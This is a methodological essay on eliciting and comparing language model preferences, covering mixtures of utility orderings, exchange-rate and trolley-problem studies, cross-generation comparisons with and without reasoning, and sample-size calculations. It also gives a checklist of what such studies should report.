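A utility scale assumes that one ordering lies behind all of a model's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, September 2026) tested that assumption on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared pairs from four sets of 50 items, choosing the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. The last set came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers to such dilemmas.

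The researchers showed each model every pair in both orders and under four wordings, with randomly chosen letters as labels. The models with built-in reasoning produced a reasoning trace before answering, and the researchers recorded only the final choice.

They checked whether the choices obeyed a rule called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model picks x over y 84% of the time and y over z 56% of the time, it should pick x over z at least 84% of the time. All the models broke this rule more often than sampling noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. On the Moral Machine items, the average shortfall was 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points larger than noise would produce, depending on the model.

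A single ordering guarantees the rule only if every outcome is equally noisy, so Chawla and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single ordering can explain the choices, however noisy they are. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used gives each outcome its own variance. If x, y and z have means of 1, 0 and −0.5 and standard deviations of 0.6, 0.8 and 3, it predicts that a language model will choose x over y 84% of the time and y over z 56% of the time, but x over z only 69% of the time.

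A cycle of preferences is stronger evidence. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. No Thurstonian utilities can produce this cycle, whatever their variances.

A mixture of consistent orderings can. Suppose a third of a model's answers follow the order x, y, z, a third follow y, z, x, and a third follow z, x, y. The model will pick x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with orderings in place of voters. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry scales:

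P(i over j) = Σk πk [αk/2 + (1 − αk) / (1 + e^(−(θik − θjk)))]

Here πk is the share of answers that follow ordering k, θik is the utility of item i in that ordering, and αk is the chance that the model chooses between the two options at random. The formula resembles the sum over reasoning traces, but it sums over a few orderings instead.

The researchers counted the orderings with a measure that equals 2 when two orderings have equal weight and about 1.4 when their weights are 90% and 10%. On the Moral Machine items, it ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.57 for the human votes. In the human ordering with the most weight (59%), people spared children and pregnant women. In another (26%), they spared law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives.

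Chawla and colleagues then held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single scale in most combinations of model and task. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and cities. These results support the claim that several orderings often predict better than one, but not a specific size for the improvement, because the paper plots the gains without stating an average.

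There are several reasons to be careful about the number of orderings:

- In eight of the 28 combinations, the fit gave essentially all the weight to one ordering, although the choices still broke the transitivity rule. Something other than a mixture must explain those violations.
- Five of the seven models appeared to have more than one ordering of jokes, yet the extra orderings hardly improved predictions about jokes.
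- DeepSeek-R1's score of 4.89 is close to the maximum of 5, and in tests on artificial data the method recovered five orderings less accurately than four or fewer.

Finding several orderings also doesn't imply that a model has several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver, the 19th-largest city, as third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and as 41st in its main ordering. Its beliefs about Denver are inconsistent, and the same kind of inconsistency could produce several orderings of moral outcomes.

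DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, both reasoning models, have the two highest counts on the Moral Machine items. We would expect this if a model applies different priorities in different reasoning traces, but the study did not run any model both with and without reasoning.

If a model does mix orderings, a single utility scale can show a preference that none of them contains. Suppose that lives in two countries count equally in half of a model's traces, while in the other half one life in the second country counts as much as 100 in the first. If choices in both kinds of trace are equally sensitive to the number of lives, the model will split its choices evenly between ten lives in the first country and one in the second, and a researcher would report an exchange rate of ten.

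Reasoning could also change the share of answers that follow each ordering without changing the orderings. The fitted utilities would then fail the test for the same structure, even though the model still uses the same orderings. A researcher could check for this by fitting the mixture to direct and reasoned answers together and letting only the shares differ between them.

Models with similar overall rankings can also differ on the components of those rankings. On the Moral Machine items, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings, but some of their component orderings disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had dissimilar overall rankings but shared some components.

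### Utilities and behavior

Even if direct and reasoned answers passed every test of invariance, both might measure something that matters only in forced choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer.

They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in four domains: religions, animals, countries and political policies. In the first three, the outcomes were numbers of people or animals saved. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, and no model scored below 0.889 in any domain, so the preferences are coherent by the usual standard.

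The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did every task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

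| Comparison | How often the first entry won, ties excluded |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so it is consistent with no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome, and larger utility gaps didn't produce one either. The other comparisons show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference.

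The models did not reason during the elicitation, which ran at temperature 0, or during the main writing tasks. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the essay task with reasoning on and again found no effect. They did not fit utilities to reasoned choices, so the experiment does not show whether utilities from reasoned answers would predict behavior better than utilities from direct ones.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that elicited preferences don't act as incentives, and their controls make this convincing for writing quality. But a model can prefer one outcome to another without writing better to get it. In three of the four domains, even the low-ranked outcomes saved lives, so a model that always does its best would have no reason to write worse for them. Utilities may predict what a model will recommend better than how hard it will work. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026)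 in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

A similar experiment could help decide between direct and reasoned answers. A researcher would find pairs of options on which a model reverses its preference when it reasons, then put the same tradeoffs into longer tasks that don't require picking a letter, such as dividing a charity's budget. If the allocations matched the reasoned choices, those choices would be the better guide to the model's behavior. If they matched the direct choices, the reasoning trace would look more like a justification written for the question. If they matched neither, that would support the view that each procedure produces its own preferences.

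## How to compare generations without confusing values with settings

Suppose an older chat model, which can only answer directly, picks a fall in poverty over a cure for a rare disease 60% of the time. A newer hybrid model picks the fall in poverty 62% of the time when it answers directly and 90% of the time after reasoning. A researcher who compares the old model with the new model's reasoned answers will report a rise of 30 points. The new model's direct answers show where the rise comes from:

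90 − 60 = (62 − 60) + (90 − 62) = 2 + 28

Replacing the old model with the new one adds 2 points, and turning on reasoning adds 28. In log-odds, the increases are 0.08 and 1.71.

### The missing measurements

This calculation uses three of four possible measurements.

| | Direct answer | Reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | Unknown |
| New model | 62% | 90% |

The meaning of the 28-point difference depends on the old model's unknown result with reasoning. If reasoning would take the old model to 88%, the generations differ by 2 points in either mode. If reasoning would leave it at 60%, they differ by 2 points when they answer directly and by 30 when they reason. In that case, the new model's training would have changed how reasoning affects this choice, which is a real difference between generations. A study should therefore report the difference for each mode separately.

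The problem is worse when the new model cannot answer directly, as with GPT-6 Astra. The researcher then has only the 60% and the 90%. If x is the percentage that the new model would give in a direct answer, the equation becomes:

90 − 60 = (x − 60) + (90 − x)

This holds for every x. If x is 85, changing the model adds 25 points and reasoning adds 5. If x is 40, changing the model subtracts 20 points and reasoning adds 50. Collecting more answers makes the 60% and 90% estimates more precise but gives no information about x.

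The researcher can instead ask the old model to reason in its visible reply. Suppose it then picks the fall in poverty 80% of the time, which leaves a gap of 10 points. This is a fairer comparison than 60% against 90%, but the gap still combines the change of model with the difference between an explanation written on request and a trace from a model trained to reason. Asking for the explanation also changes the prompt. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, this request increased position bias, so the old model's 80% could include a distortion that the new model's 90% does not.

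Prompted reasoning is more useful when the gap between the models is very large. An old model might pick an outcome 10% of the time when it answers directly and 15% of the time when it writes an explanation first, while the new model picks it 90% of the time. Trained reasoning would then have to move the old model by about 80 points to explain the gap. A researcher can check whether turning on reasoning moves any hybrid model that far on similar pairs.

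### Exchange rates in GPT-4o and later models

Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, reran the exchange-rate test from *Utility Engineering* because none of the models in the original study was still close to the frontier. In that study, GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives roughly 20 times as much as American lives. In the first rerun, in October 2025, most newer models valued white people, men and US immigration officers less than other groups, and only Grok valued the groups about equally. A second rerun in November covered political affiliation.

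GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally, although it valued white lives at about a twentieth of the others. Anthropic's Claude models remained closest to GPT-4o. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 does not by itself show that OpenAI made its models more egalitarian.

However, GPT-4o answers directly, and developers can't turn off reasoning in GPT-5. Mazeika wrote in a public discussion of the original study that letting models reason brought their exchange rates much closer to 1. GPT-5 could therefore look more egalitarian than GPT-4o even if their direct answers were the same. The effort level matters too, because at "minimal" effort, GPT-5 may write very little before answering.

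Reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation. Developers can't turn it off in GPT-5 Mini or GPT-5 Nano either, yet both models valued the groups very differently. Kimi K2, which had no reasoning mode at the time, was closer to GPT-5 than to GPT-4o. Because these models were trained differently, comparing them can't show how much reasoning contributed in GPT-5.

The results support the claim that many of the newer models favored some groups over others when answering this question, but not a claim about how OpenAI's values changed between 2024 and 2025.

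Even the exchange rates within one model depend on the prompt. A critic of the original study reworded the prompt so that the options read less like two pieces of news, and GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. Anyone repeating the test on a newer model should therefore use the original prompt word for word and also run a reworded version on both the older and newer models.

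### Coherence in newer models

Researchers can also compare how well fitted utilities predict new choices. This table shows the settings used for two such measurements and for a study of moral dilemmas.

| Study | Reasoning | Temperature | How researchers read the choice | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues, chat models up to early 2025 | Off | 1 | Counted "A" and "B" | 20 per pair |
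| Zhou and Ackerman, seven newer models | Off | 0 | Recorded the written choice | Both orders of each pair |
| Himmelreich, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini against o3 and o3-mini | Only in o3 and o3-mini | API default | Sorted replies into yes, no, unclear and refusal | 1,000 or 100 per prompt |

Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman reported an average of 94.4% for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Both studies used the same reasoning mode, so reasoning can't explain the difference, but they used different temperatures and different outcomes.

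Accuracy can differ between types of outcome by more than the 2.4-point gap. Zhou and Ackerman's average accuracy was 98.6% for religions and 92.1% for political policies, a difference of 6.5 points, while the averages for the seven models ranged only from 93.4% to 95.6%. GPT-4o's figure comes from a list that mixes kayaks, policies and disasters, and nobody knows how the model would have scored on Zhou and Ackerman's outcomes.

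The temperature could also affect accuracy. At a temperature of 1, random variation in 20 answers can reverse the recorded winner of a close pair, which lowers the highest accuracy that any set of utilities could achieve. At 0, this error almost disappears. The comparison supports the conclusion that newer models' direct choices still fit a ranking well, but it gives no good reason to think that these models have become more coherent.

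### The trolley problem in chat and reasoning models

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on two well-known dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push someone in front of the trolley. The reasoning model endorsed the sacrifice more often, and the researchers asked whether better reasoning was making models more utilitarian.

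In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with four models and four wordings. OpenAI had already retired o1-mini, so he used o3-mini as the closest replacement. The original wording named the trolley problem and included the question "Should I pull the lever?" In the other three, he reversed the order of "Yes or No", described the scenario in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. This table shows how often each model said yes.

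| Model | Original wording | Reversed answers | Full description | Morally permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |

On the trolley problem, o3 said yes 72 points more often than GPT-4o with the original wording, but 6 points less often with a full description. GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason, also agreed with the reasoning models under every wording. The claim that reasoning made the models more utilitarian on this problem therefore doesn't hold.

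Himmelreich thinks GPT-4o's figure was low because the request for advice triggered refusals. With the original wording, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. Leaving out those replies would not have fixed the comparison, because the wording also affected GPT-4o's clear answers. Of the remaining 31 answers, 14 (45%) were yes, while every clear answer from o3 was yes.

The footbridge results are harder to dismiss. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini endorsed pushing the person 71% of the time and o3 43%, while neither chat model ever did. But when asked whether pushing was morally permissible, GPT-4o mini endorsed it 92% of the time. None of the four models ran both with and without reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between them.

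The most worrying result comes from a single version of GPT-4o, which said yes to the original trolley prompt in 30.3% of 1,000 answers on 5 March 2026 but in only 14% of 100 answers nine days later. The difference is more than four standard errors, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain it. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model.

A researcher who measured an older model on the first date and a newer one on the second could have mistaken this 16-point change for a difference in values. The version name would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI's API returns an identifier, system_fingerprint, that should change when the surrounding software changes, but Himmelreich did not record it.

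### Hybrid models as a bridge

If a newer model always reasons and an older one never does, a researcher can compare each with a hybrid model that can answer with or without reasoning. For example, they could compare GPT-4.1 with GPT-6 Sol when both answer directly, then GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra when both reason. Test makers compare exams from different years in a similar way, by including some of the same questions in both.

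Suppose the four results for one pair of outcomes are:

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | Not available |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not available | 90% |

The total change is 5 + 20 + 5 = 30 points, of which the researcher would attribute 20 to reasoning and 10 to differences between models. That split implies that Astra would pick the outcome 70% of the time if it could answer directly.

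The estimate assumes that reasoning has the same effect on Astra as on Sol. If reasoning moves Astra by 30 points instead, its direct figure would be 60%, the same as GPT-4.1's. The assumption also can't hold exactly in percentage points near 0% or 100%, so log-odds make more sense when choices are lopsided.

Testing several hybrids gives some idea of how risky the assumption is. Suppose reasoning moves three hybrids by 10, 20 and 35 points on the same pair. Astra's direct figure would then be 80%, 70% or 55%, and the difference from GPT-4.1 would be +20, +10 or −5 points. The researcher should report this range and say that even the direction of the change is uncertain.

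The effect of reasoning seems to vary between models. In *Incoherent Values?*, reasoning raised strict monotonicity for GPT-5.4 Nano but lowered it for GLM-4.5.

The same data could be a useful bridge because the middle step of each ladder is an outcome from the 2025 study. Together with the fixed comparison statements, those steps give 3,000 pairs per mode, with 20 answers per pair. However, the prompt also changed between modes, so a new bridging study should keep it the same.

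Researchers don't need a bridge if both generations are hybrids. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 can each answer directly or after reasoning, so a researcher can take all four measurements. The main precaution is to set the mode explicitly, because the default changed between those two models.

### Open-weight models

With open-weight models, a researcher can run two generations with reasoning on and off, using the same temperature, prompt and hardware. Two releases from one family that support both modes, such as Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, would allow a complete comparison. The researcher could also read the logits after each reasoning trace and use the same method to extract answers from both models.

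This design shows whether reasoning affects the two generations differently. If reasoning changes the older release's score by 10 points and the newer one's by 30, applying the same correction to both would be wrong. Researchers can also repeat the experiment years later, because no company can change or withdraw weights that others have already downloaded.

Experiments on open-weight models are more useful for learning how a setting distorts a comparison than for estimating the distortion in a particular closed model, because the results may not carry over to closed models.

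Releases also differ in more than their date. A 9-billion-parameter model may have different preferences from its 8-billion-parameter predecessor because it is more capable, because its data are newer, or because its developer trained it on different examples. A researcher needs to separate these causes to explain why the two releases differ, but not to establish whether they do.

### Matching the most restricted model

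Another approach is to use only measurements that every model supports. If the newer model doesn't return logprobs and allows only the default temperature, the researcher samples answers from both models at the default temperature and counts them.

If a researcher uses logprobs for one model and counts 20 answers for the other, a difference in precision could look like a difference in values, because logprobs can distinguish extreme preferences that 20 answers can't. Counting 20 answers for both models avoids this by applying the same limit to both.

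The researcher should also keep any logprobs from the older model. They measure that model more precisely than its counts do, and comparing the two shows how much information the restriction discards.

A researcher who compares counts of GPT-4.1's direct answers with counts of Astra's reasoned answers uses the same readout for both models, but still lacks the measurements needed to separate the effect of reasoning from a difference in values. Both APIs may accept a temperature of 1, but the providers could use different hidden sampling rules.

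The pairs of outcomes need to match as well. The 2025 algorithm selected pairs separately for each model, which weakens comparisons between models. A fixed list of pairs avoids this. If the researcher uses the algorithm, both models should answer every pair it selects for either one.

Models may also assume different states of the world, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest giving them all a common baseline. For example, the prompt could include the date and the current number of deaths, and state that there is no general cure for cancer. This should reduce differences caused by newer training data. However, the added text could itself affect preferences, so the researcher should also run the original prompt.

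### Separating preferences from their scale

Fitting the scale separately can show whether reasoning changed a preference or only made the model more decisive. In the opening example, the new model's log-odds rose from 0.49 to 2.20 when it reasoned, a factor of about 4.5. One pair isn't enough to tell whether this factor applies to the model's other preferences.

Suppose the model, answering without reasoning, also picks one outcome over another 55% of the time in a second comparison and 40% of the time in a third. If reasoning multiplies every log-odds by 4.5, those figures should become 71% and 14%. If they do, the 28-point rise looks like a change of scale. If the 40% instead becomes 60%, reasoning has reversed a preference, which a change of scale can't explain.

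The researcher can fit shared utilities to many pairs while allowing each model and mode to have its own scale and position bias, then apply the Swait and Louviere test. This works only if repeated answers to the same pair differ for enough of the pairs. When all 20 answers to a pair agree, many different scales fit that pair almost equally well.

A study should report rankings and exchange rates alongside the utilities, because a uniform change of scale affects neither. If the rankings agree but the exchange rates differ, the models may rank outcomes the same way but trade them off differently. If all three differ, the researcher should look at individual pairs before describing a general change in values.

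Exchange rates are most reliable near the point of indifference. To compare two generations, researchers could ask each model to choose between one life in country Y and 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 lives in country X. They would present the options in both orders and find the number of lives at which each model chooses X half the time. With 100 answers for each number, this takes 700 answers per model and mode. The wording and the mode must match here too, because a model can make different tradeoffs when it reasons.

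### Measuring old models before they disappear

Some comparisons become impossible when a company retires a model. By the time Himmelreich repeated the trolley experiment, o1-mini was no longer available. Arctotherium notes that some models from the 2025 study were no longer available to the public nine months later.

Researchers should therefore collect data from older models before they have a particular comparison in mind. They should save every answer separately, including refusals, and not just the fitted utilities, so that later researchers can change how they handle position bias or missing answers. They should also save logprobs where the API provides them, and answers with prompted reasoning for models that have no built-in reasoning.

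An archive can't show how the old model would have responded to a question nobody asked, so it is more useful if it covers a varied set of outcomes and several wordings. It also preserves only the answers the model gave when the researcher collected them. If the surrounding software changed later, the archive may not describe the model people used in its final months.

When both models are still available, the researcher should query them on the same days, mixing requests to one with requests to the other. A provider could still change a model during the study, but repeating a few pairs every day will make a sudden change easier to notice.

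Changes can also happen over much shorter periods. A critic of *Utility Engineering* repeatedly sent GPT-4o mini the same request to choose between a small sum of money and saving a life. The model chose the money about 60% of the time in some stretches and about 10% in others. Mazeika replied that his team had not had this problem and got nearly identical exchange rates across several runs. Without recording times, a researcher could easily average results from two such periods and report a mild preference that the model did not show in either.

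### How many answers a comparison needs

For one pair, the number of independent answers needed from each model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' choice probabilities. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

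Near p = 0.5, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025 = 1,570 answers per model. With 20 answers per model, the difference would have to be about 44 points to be detected. In the opening example, detecting the 28-point effect of reasoning takes about 33 answers in each mode, but detecting the 2-point difference between generations takes about 9,300 from each model.

A single pair is still affordable. At the cost per answer of the GPT-5.4 runs in *Incoherent Values?*, 1,570 answers would cost about $0.23 without reasoning and $2.22 with it. For 1,000 separate pairs, each model would cost roughly $230 without reasoning and $2,200 with it. The reasoning runs were limited to 200 output tokens, so longer traces would cost more.

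A bridge needs more data than a direct comparison because its estimate combines the sampling errors of four percentages instead of two. In the earlier example, detecting a 5-point difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra near p = 0.5 would take about 3,140 answers for each of the four percentages, or 12,560 in total. A direct comparison between two models would take about 3,140 in total. These figures account only for sampling error, not for the risk that reasoning affects the models differently.

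### Pooling over many pairs

A researcher can collect fewer answers per pair by measuring the average change across pairs. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a newer model puts more weight on reducing poverty than an older one, and has 79 pairs that each contain one option that reduces poverty. If the newer model picks that option 5 percentage points more often in every pair, 20 answers per pair give 1,580 answers per model, which is enough to detect the change.

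The change will probably vary from pair to pair. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true changes, K the number of pairs and m the number of answers per pair from each model. Near p = 0.5, the squared standard error of the average change is:

τ²/K + 0.5/(Km)

Collecting more answers per pair reduces only the second term. The table shows what is needed to detect an average change of 5 points, assuming the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points.

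| Answers per pair | Pairs needed | Total answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2, one in each order | 817 | 1,634 |
| 20 | 110 | 2,200 |
| 100 | 48 | 4,800 |
| 1,570 | 33 | 51,810 |

For estimating an average, asking about many pairs a few times is much more efficient than asking about a few pairs many times. But a researcher who does this can't say much about any particular pair. With two answers per pair, it is also hard to tell indifference from position bias.

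Pooling can hide changes in opposite directions. If the newer model gives more weight to poverty at home and less to poverty abroad, the average change could be 0 even though both preferences changed. The researcher should choose the groups of pairs and the expected direction before looking at the results. Himmelreich similarly recommends registering the method in advance, because a researcher who tries several prompts can end up reporting only the one with the most striking result.

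Pairs that share an outcome aren't fully independent. If "global poverty falls by 10%" appears in 40 pairs and the newer model chooses it more often than the older model does, the results for all 40 will tend to shift together. To account for this, the researcher can repeatedly resample outcomes rather than pairs when calculating the uncertainty.

Fitting utilities also pools answers. In the 2025 study, each of the 500 outcomes appeared in about 36 pairs on average, so about 717 answers contributed directly to its utility. If two models had compared an outcome with the same alternatives, that many answers would be enough to detect a difference of about 7 percentage points in how often they picked it.

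Testing every outcome creates false alarms, however. If nothing changed and the researcher tested 500 outcomes at the 5% level, about 25 would appear to have changed. A strict correction for 500 tests raises the number of answers needed to detect a 5-point difference from 1,570 to about 4,480 per model for each outcome.

A claim that values stayed the same also needs enough data. Finding no difference with 20 answers is weak evidence of stability. To show that two models differ by less than 5 percentage points on a pair near 50–50, a researcher needs about 1,710 answers from each, even if their true probabilities are equal.

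All these calculations assume independent answers. Twenty final letters sampled after one reasoning trace don't count as 20 reasoned answers. Collecting many answers on one day also doesn't protect against changes in the provider's software. Himmelreich's first 1,000 answers had a standard error of only 1.5 points, but his next set was 16 points lower.

### What a study should report

- The exact model version, the provider, the dates of collection and any system_fingerprint or similar identifier.
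- Whether the model reasoned, the effort level, the output limit and the number of reasoning tokens for each answer.
- The temperature and top_p that the researcher requested, and whether the API accepted and applied them.
- The full prompts, including the option labels, and the results for each wording.
- Whether probabilities came from logprobs or counts, and how the researcher identified the chosen option.
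- The number of independent answers per pair in each order, and how the researcher selected the pairs.
- The share of refusals, unclear answers and answers cut short, and how the analysis treated them. Studies that use logprobs should also give the option mass.
- The method for fitting utilities, including the scale and any position term, with rankings and exchange rates for comparison.
- The difference between repeated runs of the same model with the same settings.
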